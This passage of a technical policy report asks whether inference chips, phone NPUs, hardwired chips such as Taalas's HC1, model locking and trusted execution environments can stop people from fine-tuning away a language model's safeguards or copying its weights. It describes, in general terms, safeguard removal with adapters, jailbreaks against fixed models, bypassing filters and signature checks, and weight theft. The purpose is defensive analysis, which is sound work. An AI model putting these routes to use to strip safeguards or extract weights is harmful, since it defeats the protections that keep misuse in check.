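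Engineers have also trained models on Inferentia itself. Rand's *AI Model Optimization on AWS Inferentia and Trainium* describes training an image classifier on a two-core Inferentia2 machine with AWS software from late 2024. Changes to the number format, the batch size and the way data reached the chip raised the training speed from 252 to 1,093 images a second. The hardware stayed the same, which indicates that much of a chip's apparent weakness at training can come from software. Rand used random images to measure speed, so the experiment did not show that the model learned anything, and a large language model would put more strain on the memory.

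*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that inference chips could be repurposed for training, and it also cites Rand as evidence, in this case an earlier post. The paper concludes that a treaty could rely on future chips only if designers made them deliberately inefficient at training. AWS has a simpler way to control training on Inferentia. Customers rent the chips in Amazon's data centres, so AWS could forbid training on them and monitor for it, although it could do the same on its GPUs.

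### Fixed ordering and Etched's Sohu

According to the same paper, some inference chips may already be of little use for training because they run operations in an inflexible order. Its examples of inference hardware are Groq's chips, Inferentia and Sohu, a chip from the start-up Etched. Inferentia2 does not fit that description, and a compiler sets the order of operations on Groq's LPU. Sohu looks like the best candidate because Etched announced it in 2024 as a chip only for transformers, the kind of model behind nearly all current language models.

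Restricting a chip to transformers does not necessarily prevent it from training them, because a transformer's backward pass multiplies by the same weight matrices as its forward pass, transposed. To prevent training, the wiring would need a more specific restriction. For example, it might carry results from each layer to the next with no path back, or let the chip read its weights in only one order, so that it could not multiply by the transpose. Either would be a limit of the circuit itself that software could not easily work around. Sohu runs only transformers, but it is uncertain whether it has either limit.

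Even on a chip that can't run a backward pass, users who could change the weights or add an adapter could still train with MeZO or a similar forward-only method. To prevent training altogether, a designer would have to block changes to the weights as well as the backward pass.

### Apple's Neural Engine and other NPUs

The inference accelerators most people own are the NPUs in their phones and laptops. Apple has built its version, the Neural Engine, into its phone chips since 2017 and its Mac chips since 2020. According to *Apple Neural Engine* (2026), a study of how the hardware behaves, more than 2.5 billion Apple devices are in use, and nearly every active iPhone and iPad has the engine.

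App developers normally use Apple's Neural Engine through Core ML, Apple's software for running models. Kumaresan (2026), in *Orion*, reports that Core ML automatically assigns each piece of work to the CPU, the GPU or the Neural Engine, and that developers cannot use it to calculate gradients on the engine. These are limits of the software, and both studies found that a program can reach the engine without Core ML.

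Kumaresan then used the Neural Engine in a desktop Mac to train a language model with 110 million weights on simple children's stories. At first, each step took 5.1 seconds, including 4.2 seconds of recompiling, because the engine's compiler builds the weights into each program as constants and every training step changes them. Kumaresan notes that the need to recompile had seemed a fundamental obstacle to training. The obstacle was largely in the software tools rather than the hardware, and a quicker way of supplying new weights cut the 4.2 seconds to about half a second. With that change, 1,000 steps took 22 minutes.

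Other limits of the engine are firmer. It calculates in 16-bit floating point, which cannot represent numbers above 65,504, and overflow was one reason an earlier project's training runs failed after a single step. It also ran only the forward pass and the part of the backward pass that carries the error from layer to layer (dX in the earlier notation), while the CPU calculated the loss and the weight gradients (dW) and updated the weights. Adapter training should suit this split better, since it needs no dW for the original weights.

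It is often hard to tell from outside whether a failure comes from the circuits or the compiler. *Apple Neural Engine* found that the hardware reports support for some operations that never run on it, such as three-dimensional convolution. Kumaresan catalogues 20 restrictions, including operations that the compiler rejects and others that the engine computes incorrectly without reporting an error. He attributes many of them to the design of Apple's chip and compiler rather than to NPUs in general.

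The trained model was poor. In the longest run, which used the slower method and took 85 minutes, the loss fell from 12.3 to 6.2. At a loss of 6.2, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 0.2%, compared with 0.003% for blind guessing among its 32,000 tokens. Kumaresan acknowledges that a useful model would need many more steps. Training also reached only about 3.5% of the engine's measured peak speed. The experiment is evidence that the engine can take part in training, but not that it is a practical choice for it. More than one chip can do this, because *Apple Neural Engine* also reports a training run, whose final accuracy on different generations of the hardware agreed to within 0.001.

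Kumaresan's work on adapters may matter more for misuse. It includes programs that keep the original weights fixed and take an adapter as ordinary input data, so a user can swap adapters without recompiling. Kumaresan had not yet connected these programs to a complete model. But if they work as designed, an NPU could run an altered model without training one, because the adapter could come from another computer.

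Kumaresan suspects that Qualcomm's Hexagon NPUs, which are in many Android phones, also have undocumented restrictions and fixed weights, but tested only Apple's engine. Zheng and colleagues designed their adapter training for phone NPUs, with models about 20 to 40 times as large as Kumaresan's. The evidence so far is that NPUs make training awkward but don't prevent it.

### The GPU and CPU beside the NPU

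An NPU's limits matter little if the same device contains another processor without them. Phones and laptops also have a CPU, which runs ordinary programs, and a GPU, which draws the screen and can run AI models. The NPU is not always the fastest of the three. On Kumaresan's Mac, the CPU generated text from a small model at 283 tokens a second and the Neural Engine at 170. Kumaresan also notes that Apple's GPU currently outperforms the Neural Engine on language models, and that MLX, a framework from Apple's researchers, supports training on that GPU.

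The broadest measurements of training on consumer hardware come from Tether Data's *An Edge-First Generalized LLM LoRA Fine-Tuning Framework for Heterogeneous GPUs* (2025). Tether Data, part of the cryptocurrency company Tether, extended llama.cpp, a widely used free program for running models on personal computers. The program already offered full fine-tuning, but only on the CPU. Tether Data added adapter training and the backward-pass operations needed to run it on GPUs from NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Apple, Qualcomm and Arm, and released the code publicly. Before this, the program could not train a language model on a phone's GPU only because nobody had written the software.

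On Qualcomm's phone GPU, the Adreno 830, large multiplications crashed the program. The engineers traced the fault to an undocumented 128 MiB limit in the driver, the software that controls the GPU, and solved it by splitting each large multiplication into smaller ones.

Tether Data timed adapter training on a version of Qwen3 with 1.7 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each:

| GPU | Typical device | One pass through the data | Full training (eight passes) |
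|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA RTX 4090 | Desktop | 5.5 minutes | 45 minutes |
| AMD 7900 XTX | Desktop | 13 minutes | 1.7 hours |
| Intel Arc A770 | Desktop | 20 minutes | 2.7 hours |
| Apple M3 Pro | Laptop | 40 minutes | 5.3 hours |
| Qualcomm Adreno 830 | Phone | 1 hour 40 minutes | 13 hours |
| Arm Mali-G715 | Phone | 7 hours 40 minutes | 61 hours |

The slowest phone GPU took about 80 times as long as the fastest desktop one, close to the 100-fold slowdown that would make a chip useless for pre-training, but it still finished in two and a half days. The job was small, because the project's two data sets contained only 200 invented emails and 297 biomedical questions, but removing safeguards can take even fewer examples. The Adreno needed very roughly half a minute per example, so a set of ten, the size of the smallest that Qi and colleagues used, would take about five minutes per pass.

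Training this way did not noticeably harm the results. Tether Data's models scored between 79% and 94% on the biomedical questions, and models trained with standard software scored between 78% and 86%. Another language model compared the two groups' answers and chose Tether Data's 45% to 48% of the time.

The most important qualification is that the other models Tether Data tested were small, with about 0.6 to 1.1 billion weights. Models of this size contain much less knowledge than the ones whose misuse worries safety researchers, so a phone owner who removed the safeguards from one would gain little. But phones are getting closer to fine-tuning more capable models. Geyko and colleagues trained an adapter for an 8-billion-weight model using less memory than many current phones have in total. Desktop computers can already fine-tune much larger models, since an RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory,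 enough for the 33-billion-weight model in *QLoRA*.

A rule that covered only NPUs would therefore do almost nothing to stop fine-tuning on phones and laptops. It would also have to cover GPUs and CPUs, which people need for games, video and other everyday tasks. Manufacturers also could not easily block only training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of blocking backpropagation as low and adds that it may be impossible, partly because backpropagation is mathematically similar to other operations.

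### Devices whose owners cannot install software

Among consumer devices, a hardware limit on fine-tuning would work best on those that run only their manufacturer's software. Suppose a car or a smart speaker has a built-in assistant and starts only programs that carry the manufacturer's digital signature. Its processor may be able to train a model, but the owner cannot run a training program on it. If the device also checks the signature on the model file, the owner cannot replace the model with an altered version from another computer. Most owners would never get past these checks, and those who tried would have to defeat them before they could fine-tune anything on the device.

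In such a device, the lock provides most of the protection, whether the chip is an NPU or a powerful GPU. The choice of chip starts to matter if the lock fails. A speaker with a small NPU, a slow CPU and barely enough memory for its own model would still be poorly suited to running a backward pass, whereas a car with a large GPU could run one more easily. Weak hardware is thus a useful second barrier to training on the device, though it would not stop an intruder from loading weights or an adapter altered elsewhere.

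An iPhone ordinarily installs only apps that Apple has approved, whereas Mac owners can install what they like. Apple's rules for iPhone apps forbid private interfaces like those Kumaresan used to reach the Neural Engine, but approved apps may use the GPU through Metal, Apple's public programming interface for graphics and computing. Tether Data wrote its Apple version for Metal and reports that the same code runs on Macs, iPhones and iPads. Apple could still reject apps that train models, but that would be a store policy rather than a hardware limit.

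An app that trains a model on a phone normally trains one that came with the app, so the phone's built-in assistant keeps its safeguards as long as other apps cannot read or change the assistant's weights. Blocking that access may be enough for a manufacturer protecting a secret model, provided that it also refuses outside adapters or inspects them carefully, and that the owner cannot copy the weights out of the device's storage. An owner who could copy them could fine-tune the model on any desktop computer with a suitable GPU. Blocking access also does not stop users from fine-tuning open-weight models that they download.

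Unlike a hardwired chip, a locked programmable device lets the manufacturer replace a faulty model with a signed update. But anyone who obtained the signing key could install an altered model on every device that accepts that key.

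## Chips with the model built into the circuits

A locked device stops its owner from replacing the model only while the lock holds, but a hardwired chip needs no lock on its main weights because they are part of the wiring and no program can rewrite them. The leading example is the HC1, announced in February 2026 by the Toronto start-up Taalas, which has since agreed to sell itself to the chipmaker AMD. The chip has Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights, built in. Taalas designed the HC1 for speed and low cost, so it shows how hardwiring affects a model when the chip isn't designed as a safeguard.

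### How Taalas turns weights into wiring

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, with transistors at the bottom and metal wiring above them. The manufacturer prints each pattern through a photomask, which works like a stencil for light. In a mask ROM (a read-only memory whose data is set by the photomasks during manufacturing), every storage cell has the same transistor, and the stored value depends on how the wiring connects that transistor.

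Taalas keeps the exact workings of the HC1 secret, but its executives outlined them to The Next Platform for *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), and its patent filing describes the memory. Pai (2026) summarises the filing in *Ankhdjet*, a project to design such chips with open-source tools.

Taalas first rounds the model's weights. Meta published Llama's weights at 16 bits each, and the HC1 stores them as a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit values. Taalas then translates the rounded weights into a pattern of vias, tiny vertical connections that determine which read-out line each transistor joins. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the chip, prints the pattern in two metal layers. The other layers, about a hundred according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), are the same for every model.

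When the chip runs, it switches on a row of these transistors. Each transistor's via determines whether it changes the voltage on a read-out line, and a sense amplifier turns that voltage into a 0 or a 1. The patent filing describes nothing after this read-out. Ljubisa Bajic, Taalas's chief executive, told The Next Platform that a single transistor both stores a weight and multiplies by it. Pai believes that ordinary digital logic does the multiplying after the read-out. In both accounts the metal sets the weight's value, and a mask ROM has no way to write a new one.

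Since only two layers change, Taalas says it can go from receiving an unfamiliar model to having working cards in two months.

A language model can't run from read-only memory (ROM) alone, because its context cache, which holds results for earlier tokens, grows with every token the model reads or writes. The HC1 therefore also has a block of SRAM, which holds the context cache and any adapters. The chip has 53 billion transistors and measures 815 mm², close to the largest size a manufacturer can print in one piece.

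### Speed, power and quality

In Taalas's announcement, *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic puts the HC1's speed at 17,000 tokens a second for one user, nearly ten times that of the fastest rival. He also claims that it costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power. Taalas ran these tests itself. Journalists who tried its public chatbot saw slightly lower speeds. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports almost 16,000 tokens a second, and CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* reports 15,000 to 16,000 on typical questions. The CNX Software figures come from the chatbot's own display, so they are not independent, but nobody who has used it seems to doubt that the chip is extremely fast. By NVIDIA's figures, an H200 GPU runs the same model at about 230 tokens a second.

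Bajic told The Next Platform that one card draws about 200 watts and a ten-card server draws 2,500. The energy per token is harder to establish. Manohararajah and Thangarasa, who are designing a competing chip at the start-up Exstill, point out in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (2026) that Taalas has not published how many users one chip serves at once. If a card serves a single user at full speed, each token takes about 12 millijoules. They tested a newer NVIDIA GPU, the B300, with a model about a fifth the size of Llama 3.1 8B, and measured 994 millijoules per token when it served one user and 347 when it served sixteen at once.

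Coarse rounding reduces the model's quality, and Bajic acknowledges some loss compared with the same model on a GPU. Manohararajah and Thangarasa tried to measure the loss through Taalas's public service. The service does not provide the probabilities behind its choices, so they had it continue the openings of public documents and counted how often it picked a different token from the 16-bit model. They used earlier tests of 35 other compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B to relate these disagreements to prediction quality. They estimate that the HC1 needs 14.6% more bits than the 16-bit model to encode each byte of text, where fewer bits mean better predictions. That would put it at about the level of an uncompressed model with 1.7 billion weights.

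Exstill has a commercial interest in that comparison, and the estimate is indirect. It also covers text prediction, not refusals, so it doesn't show whether the rounding weakened the safeguards that Meta trained into Llama.

### The models that were due to follow

Bajic announced two successors in February. A mid-sized reasoning model, also on the HC1 design, was due in Taalas's laboratories in spring 2026 and on its public service shortly afterwards. A leading-edge model would follow in winter on a denser chip, the HC2, which uses a standard 4-bit number format. Taalas told The Next Platform that each HC2 would hold 20 billion weights, so larger models would need several chips.

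Neither appears to have arrived by early December 2026. In August, 凤凰网's *AMD出手收购Taalas* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AMD deal, still gave that summer as the date for the HC2. In November, Manohararajah and Thangarasa described the HC1 with only one model, Llama 3.1 8B. The same month, LeMagIT's *Puces IA : AMD consolide son offre avec les puces de Taalas* (2026) reported it was still unclear how AMD would combine the technology with its other chips.

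The reasoning model is about six months overdue, though the HC2 model is not late yet. The reasoning model should have needed only new metal layers on a working design, so until it appears, the two-month turnaround remains a company claim. The delay may be due to the sale or to technical problems at Taalas.

### Research designs

Engineers elsewhere have published several other ways to hardwire a language model. The most ambitious is Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, who worked out how to build the 120-billion-weight version of gpt-oss into 16 chips. Their method exploits the fact that a 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. Many inputs to a neuron therefore share the same weight, and the chip can add them up before multiplying:

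$$a x_1 + a x_2 + \dots + a x_n = a\,(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n)$$

Each neuron has one region for each of the 16 possible weight values, and a wire carries each input to the region that matches its weight. The weights exist only as the routes of these wires, which all run through the upper metal layers, so the 16 chips can share 60 of their 70 photomasks. Nobody has manufactured the chips, but Liu and colleagues used detailed layouts and simulations to estimate a speed of about 250,000 tokens a second across many users.

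Smaller designs are meant for phones and other edge devices. *ROMA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fits a 3-billion-weight Llama model at 4 bits per weight, or an 8-billion-weight one at 2 bits, into a single chip's ROM. *BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *TOM* (2026) use models whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, which removes the need for multiplication. BitROM stores two such weights in one transistor.

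Pai uses the same kind of model but makes the design process public. The Ankhdjet software converts a downloadable model into the pattern for the photomasks. Pai has run it on a whole model with 2 billion weights, and estimates that a chip made with a modern process could hold them all. The test chip Pai has submitted for manufacture uses a much older process and holds only a tiny array of weights. It should be ready in 2027.

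Li's Immutable Tensor Architecture stores all changeable data on the computer the chip plugs into. The chip multiplies by its fixed weights, and the host computer keeps the context cache and calculates attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones. Li has tested the idea with calculations and small prototypes on reprogrammable chips, but has not yet measured the accuracy of a complete model.

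| Design | Model | What remains writable | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B at 3 and 6 bits | Context cache and adapters, on the chip | Manufactured, with a public service |
| Liu and colleagues | gpt-oss 120B at 4 bits | Context cache and embedding tables, in memory beside each chip | Layout and simulation |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3B at 4 bits or 8B at 2 bits | Context cache and adapters, on the chip | Research design |
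| Zhang and colleagues | Three-valued weights | Context cache and adapters, on the chip | Layout and simulation |
| *TOM* | Three-valued weights | Adapters, on the chip | Simulation |
| Pai | Three-valued weights | Context cache on the chip, output table on the host | Small test chip submitted |
| Li | Llama 2 7B at 4 bits | Context cache, on the host | Calculations and small prototypes |

Some of these designs keep part of the model outside the fixed circuits. Liu and colleagues store the embedding tables, which convert tokens into the numbers the first layer works on, in ordinary rewritable memory. Pai leaves the table that produces the final probabilities to the host computer. In Li's design, the host handles intermediate results at every layer, so whoever controls it could interfere with the model's calculations without changing the weights. This kind of tampering did comparatively little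 damage to safeguards in *TamperBench*, but a chip that keeps all its calculations on board would give an attacker fewer ways to interfere.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa have designed a chip whose circuits suit one model architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of the layers, but which lets users load new weights. The chip exists only as a detailed design. They expect it to generate about 20,000 tokens a second for each of twelve users with a 1.7-billion-weight model. If that estimate is right, a small model does not need permanent weights to run at the HC1's speed. Customers who care only about speed could choose a chip like this one, which would also run altered weights.

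### What an adapter can change

Bajic advertises the HC1's "support for fine-tuning via low-rank adapters", so the model's behaviour can be changed even though its base weights cannot. *Taalas HC1*, a newsletter article from The Kaitchup, makes the same point. In *TamperBench*, adapters damaged safeguards almost as much as full fine-tuning did, so a hardwired chip that accepts anyone's adapter offers little protection against safeguard removal.

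Taalas has given very few details of this feature. In its announcement and its interview with The Next Platform, it does not say whether customers may load their own adapters or only Taalas can. It also does not say whether the HC1 can train an adapter or only run one trained elsewhere.

A rough calculation suggests that the chip would have difficulty training an adapter by the usual method. An ordinary SRAM cell uses six transistors per bit, so even if all 53 billion transistors were used for SRAM, they would hold only about 1.1 GB. *FinLoRA* needed 8.3 GB to train an adapter for a model of the same size. About 4 GB of that held the model's weights, which the HC1 stores in ROM, but the other 4 GB would not fit. Shorter training passages would reduce the memory needed, and a host computer could store some of the data. The chip would also have to multiply by the transpose of its weights for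 the backward pass, and Taalas has not disclosed whether the wiring allows this.

Forward-only training would avoid the transposed multiplication and most of the memory that backpropagation needs. It would require a user to change the adapter repeatedly and measure the loss each time, but users of the public service can't measure the loss because the service returns no probabilities. Someone with direct access to a card might face fewer restrictions.

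Whether the HC1 accepts adapters trained elsewhere matters more than whether it can train them, because anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B and train an adapter for it on a desktop GPU. The adapter might work less well on the chip's 3- and 6-bit version of the model than on the version it was trained on, but *QLoRA* showed that adapters can work well on top of coarsely rounded weights.

Designers include adapters partly because a chip that can do only one job is hard to sell. *TOM* describes adapters as ideal for use with ROM because they leave the base weights untouched. An adapter's small tables fit in SRAM, and the chip can calculate their effect with the same circuits it uses for the base model. Four of the seven designs in the table include adapters, and Liu and colleagues list adapters as future work. Li suggests putting 30% to 40% of the weights in rewritable memory, which would keep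 most of the energy savings but give someone misusing the model far more to change than an adapter does.

A designer could not keep adapters out by shrinking the chip's memory, because an adapter needs far less room than the context does. Llama 3.1 8B adds 65,536 numbers to the context cache for every token. The adapter in *FinLoRA* had 4.7 million weights, which at the same precision would take up as much room as 72 tokens of context, and Taalas's service accepts up to 6,144. The designer would have to leave out the path that adds an adapter's output to the base model's, or make the chip check that each adapter carries the developer's digital signature. Leaving out the path would remove the flexibility that helps sell the chip. A signature check would keep some of that flexibility, but the protection would then depend on nobody bypassing the check, as it does in a programmable device.

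Even without adapters, the HC1 would not keep anyone from misusing Llama 3.1 8B, because the weights are public. Anyone can run an altered copy on a laptop instead. heise online notes that a compressed version of the model runs, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer. Hardwiring could confine a model to the chip only if its developer shared the weights with no one but the chipmaker. The Next Platform speculates that Anthropic and OpenAI might order such chips for their own models. The manufacturer would then have to guard the model as carefully as the developer does because, as Pai points out, anyone with the full set of photomasks has the weights.

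### Repairing a model that cannot change

If a developer hardwires a secret model into a chip and leaves no way to add an adapter, nobody can fine-tune away the model's safeguards, but the developer cannot improve them either. Misusers can still try jailbreaks, which are requests worded to defeat a safeguard without changing any weights, and people will probably discover new ones during the chip's life. Because every chip has the same weights, a jailbreak that works on one will probably work on all of them.

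Building a model into the circuits prevents harmful updates, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI had to reverse, but it also makes any faults present at manufacture permanent.

Li considers hardwiring suitable for models that need replacing only every one or two years, such as those for medical diagnosis or legal documents, and unsuitable for models that change monthly. Li concedes that models are currently replaced more often than every one or two years, citing Meta's move from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 in three months. An owner can put off updates that improve performance, but a developer may be unable to delay responding to a serious jailbreak.

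The cheapest precaution is to find the model's faults before the chips are manufactured. 凤凰网 reports that AMD may have customers run a model on its GPUs first and move it to hardwired chips once they are satisfied. Outside testers could attack the model during that trial, and the developer could retrain it as often as necessary. A longer trial would expose more weaknesses, but the model would be older by the time the chips arrived. Even a long trial would not reveal attacks that nobody had thought of yet.

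The most direct way to fix a jailbreak after the chip is made is with an adapter, which the developer trains to refuse the requests that the jailbreak lets through and distributes as a small file. A chip that can load this adapter could also load one trained for misuse, so the developer would still need the signature check. The chip would also have to run only with the latest adapter. Otherwise an owner could restore the flawed model by removing the adapter or loading an earlier signed version.

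An external filter requires no change to the chip. Manohararajah and Thangarasa trained small guard models and plan to run them on their own hardware, where the weights are replaceable, so the operator could retrain the guard whenever a new attack appeared. The larger guard, with 4 billion weights, scored within one point of the best open guard model and flagged fewer than half as many harmless prompts. They estimate that each check would take at most a millisecond on their planned chip, while a B300 GPU takes about 38 times as long, or up to roughly 40 milliseconds. The HC1 could generate about 650 tokens in that time, but an operator could hold the answer back until the check finished, and few people would notice the delay.

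This works well for a hardwired chip in the developer's own data centre, where every request has to pass through the filter. The developer could also send risky requests to an updated model on ordinary GPUs. If the chip were in a customer's device, an owner who controlled the rest of the computer could switch the filter off. The developer could build the filter into the chip too, but a permanent filter couldn't be updated, just like the model, and a replaceable one would need its own protection against tampering.

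The last resort is to replace the chip. This would take at least Taalas's two months, because the developer first has to retrain and test the model, and somebody then has to install the new chips. Liu and colleagues estimate that new weights for their gpt-oss design would cost $44.3 million, compared with $184 million for the first version. In a data centre, technicians can swap the cards and destroy the old ones. For chips inside phones or cars, the manufacturer would have to recall the products, and owners who were exploiting the jailbreak would have the least reason to return theirs.

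## Keeping the weights inside the device

A chip that cannot train models protects a model's safeguards only while nobody can move a usable copy of the weights to a chip that can. *AI Security Priorities* contrasts weight theft with a jailbreak, which may produce unsafe answers for a while but leaves the model unchanged. A thief can remove the safeguards using relatively few training examples, keep the model's full capabilities and share the altered version with anyone.

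Licence terms do not prevent a model's weights from leaking, and a single leak is enough to defeat efforts to contain them. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a LLaMA model that leaked online even though Meta had shared it only with people who accepted its terms.

Published methods for keeping weights on a device differ in how much access they give its owner. Model locking scrambles the weights so that they work properly only on authorised hardware. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that hides code and data from the machine's operator. The secure weight module, which is still a proposal, would be a sealed device that both stores the weights and does the computing.

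| Protection | Where the weights are | What the device's owner can reach | Whom it should keep out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model locking | In ordinary storage, scrambled | The scrambled file and often the device's memory | Someone who copies the file but lacks the authorised device |
| Trusted execution environment | Encrypted in storage, readable only in protected memory | The encrypted file, prompts and answers | Someone who controls the machine's other software, including its administrator |
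| Secure weight module | Inside a sealed device | Prompts and answers | A state that has the device in its hands |

### Tying a model to particular hardware

Model locking began as a defence against piracy, meant to let a company's customers run the model it sold them while making copies useless to anyone else. *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020) describes a scheme called HPNN, in which the developer trains the model with a secret key and publishes the weights. Only a chip with the same key built in can run them correctly. Without the key, the accuracy of the test models fell by 73 to 80 percentage points.

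HPNN's weights are still a useful starting point for further training. *Deep-Lock* (Alam, Saha and colleagues, 2020) cites figures from the HPNN paper showing that an attacker with a tenth of the original training data, but no key, could fine-tune locked image classifiers to 82% accuracy on pictures of clothing and 79% on small colour photographs. Chakraborty and colleagues describe HPNN as robust against fine-tuning, which is fair only if an attacker would have no use for a model with about 80% accuracy.

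Deep-Lock encrypts every weight separately. A master key inside the device generates a different key k for each weight w, and the stored value is

$$w' = S[\,w \oplus k\,]$$

Here ⊕ flips the bits of w wherever k has a 1, and S is a fixed table that swaps each result for another value. The device reverses both steps whenever it runs the model. Alam and colleagues tried this on three image classifiers with between 86,000 and 1.25 million weights. The classifiers regained their full accuracy with the right key but did no better than guessing with wrong ones, and fine-tuning on a tenth of the training data did not help. An encrypted weight looks much like a random number, so the attacker is in effect training a new model from a bad starting point. Decryption noticeably slowed the largest model, although the researchers used unoptimised software and expect dedicated circuits to be faster.

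Other schemes rely on the chip's physical condition or on more of the device's hardware. In *Older and Wiser*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024) age the circuits of authorised chips and adjust the model to match, so that it has only 10% accuracy on other chips. *Preventing DNN Model IP Theft via Hardware Obfuscation* combines a secret key with encrypted memory for phone NPUs, because an attacker might otherwise read the weights as they travel between the memory and the NPU. With DeepAttest, Chen, Fu and colleagues restrict the device instead of the model, so that a protected device runs only models that carry its own fingerprint. This could stop an owner from loading a version that someone had altered elsewhere, though it does not keep the weights secret.

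Clifford and colleagues looked for locks that need neither a special chip nor a stored key. Their "soft" locks exploit the fact that chips differ in the arithmetic they do efficiently. Some, for example, run a model faster if many of its weights are zero. A developer can fine-tune a model to work when a share p₁ of its weights is zero and to fail when the share is p₂, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = L(p_1) + \lambda\,\big(\epsilon - L(p_2)\big)^2$$

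The first term is the model's error in its permitted form. The second, weighted by λ, is smallest when the error in the forbidden form equals ε. The researchers set ε to 5, roughly the error of a model that gives the correct answer a probability below 1%. One image classifier kept its 93% accuracy in the permitted form but fell to 10%, no better than guessing, when a quarter of its weights were set to zero. Locks based on number formats were less dependable. An attempt to separate two 8-bit formats cut accuracy in the permitted form from 88% to 47%, and accuracy in the forbidden form was only six points lower.

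Soft locks would do little to prevent safeguard removal. A chip that lacks the right circuits can imitate them in software, though this roughly halved the speed of a language model with 2.7 billion weights. Retraining can also restore the lost accuracy. Some locked models regained most of it after about five passes through the training data, while others never fully recovered. Clifford and colleagues estimate that this retraining takes about as much computing as an ordinary fine-tune, and anyone planning to remove safeguards already has a computer that can do one.

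Their "hard" locks transform the weights using a fingerprint of the hardware, and the device reverses the transformation as it loads the model. The simplest fingerprint is the number of clock cycles a GPU takes to add numbers repeatedly. It identifies a type of GPU rather than an individual card, and two NVIDIA cards built on the same chip had the same fingerprint. It has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values. At the speeds the researchers measured on a small image classifier, trying them all on one processor would take 4 to 33 days, depending on the transformation.

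A physically unclonable function provides a much stronger fingerprint. It is a pattern caused by tiny manufacturing differences, for example the values a chip's memory cells take when it powers on. The pattern can identify an individual chip and has more than 256 bits, far too many to guess.

Hard locks add little overhead in normal use. The test classifier kept its original 95.4% accuracy with the right fingerprint and scored 10% with a wrong one. Reversing the transformation took 0.3 to 2.7 seconds at loading and did not slow inference. Reliability is a bigger concern. Clifford and colleagues estimate that the memory-cell fingerprint comes out wrong about 5% of the time, and they warn that driver updates, small chip revisions and ageing could cause problems for legitimate users.

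They also state that none of their locks is secure by itself, and they assume an attacker who has the locked file but not the authorised hardware. This assumption fits a thief who copies a hospital's diagnostic model, which they suggest locking to a particular MRI scanner, but not a customer who wants to remove the safeguards from a model on their own device, since that customer has the authorised hardware. Once a hard-locked model has loaded, its readable weights are in the device's memory. Deep-Lock decrypts the weights for each query so that the whole unlocked model doesn't stay in memory, but the chip must still have each weight in readable form when it multiplies by it. Locking therefore helps against this customer only if something else prevents them from accessing the memory.

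### Encrypted weights in protected memory

Trusted execution environments are designed to keep the weights inside the device, and chipmakers already sell them for large models. Using them is called confidential computing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how a developer could use it to install a model on a customer's premises without sharing the weights. The weights stay encrypted in storage, and the processor decrypts them only inside the protected environment. Even the operating system cannot read that environment's memory, and debugging tools do not work there. The processor has to decrypt the weights because methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers are still too slow for large models.

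The decryption key must reach the protected memory without the customer gaining access to it. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the process. When the model starts, a program inside the protected environment collects signed evidence about the hardware and software. An outside service compares the evidence with approved values, and if they match, a key server sends the key directly into the protected memory. The customer's administrators can shut the machine down but cannot inspect the model.

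The software check is as important as the encryption for preventing fine-tuning, because a GPU in this mode can still train models. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained models with more than 40 billion weights on eight protected GPUs, with a 10% to 13% loss of speed. To make such a machine inference-only, a developer would approve only a program with no training function. Tether Data enabled fine-tuning on phone GPUs by writing the missing code, but that would not work here because a modified program would fail the check and never receive the key.

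The approved program would also have to reject adapters from outside. These would be harder to make than adapters for a public model such as Llama 3.1 8B, because only the developer would have a readable copy of the base model to train them on.

Protected inference is now nearly as fast as ordinary inference on well-configured systems. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, measured a loss of about 1% to 3% on such systems and 30% to 40% with standard software settings. NVIDIA likewise reports up to 98% of normal speed. Matrix multiplication is no slower. The delays come from encrypting traffic between the CPU and the GPU and among the GPUs, and each command to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a test that imitated text generation with about 181 commands per step, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. Bundling the commands reduced the slowdown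 to 4%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier research that identified transfers between the CPU and GPU as an important source of overhead on the older H100 too.

The H100 was the first GPU with this feature, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture*. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists it for all the company's data-centre generations since. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

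Chips designed for inference have been slower to get trusted execution environments. Of ten AI accelerators that Clifford and colleagues compared in 2024, only NVIDIA's H100 and H200 had one. The Groq, Qualcomm and Google inference chips on the list did not. A developer choosing from that list could not get a chip that was both poor at training and able to hide the weights. As a partial remedy, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe attaching an unprotected accelerator to a protected environment on the CPU.

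Protected memory mainly defends against people who control the rest of the machine's software. NVIDIA's design treats the operating system and the cloud provider as untrusted, but it does not cover flaws in the approved program, which might still leak the weights. Protected memory has a weaker record against physical attack, and *CloakLM* (2026) warns that someone with access to the hardware can still recover readable weights from the memory of a GPU with confidential computing.

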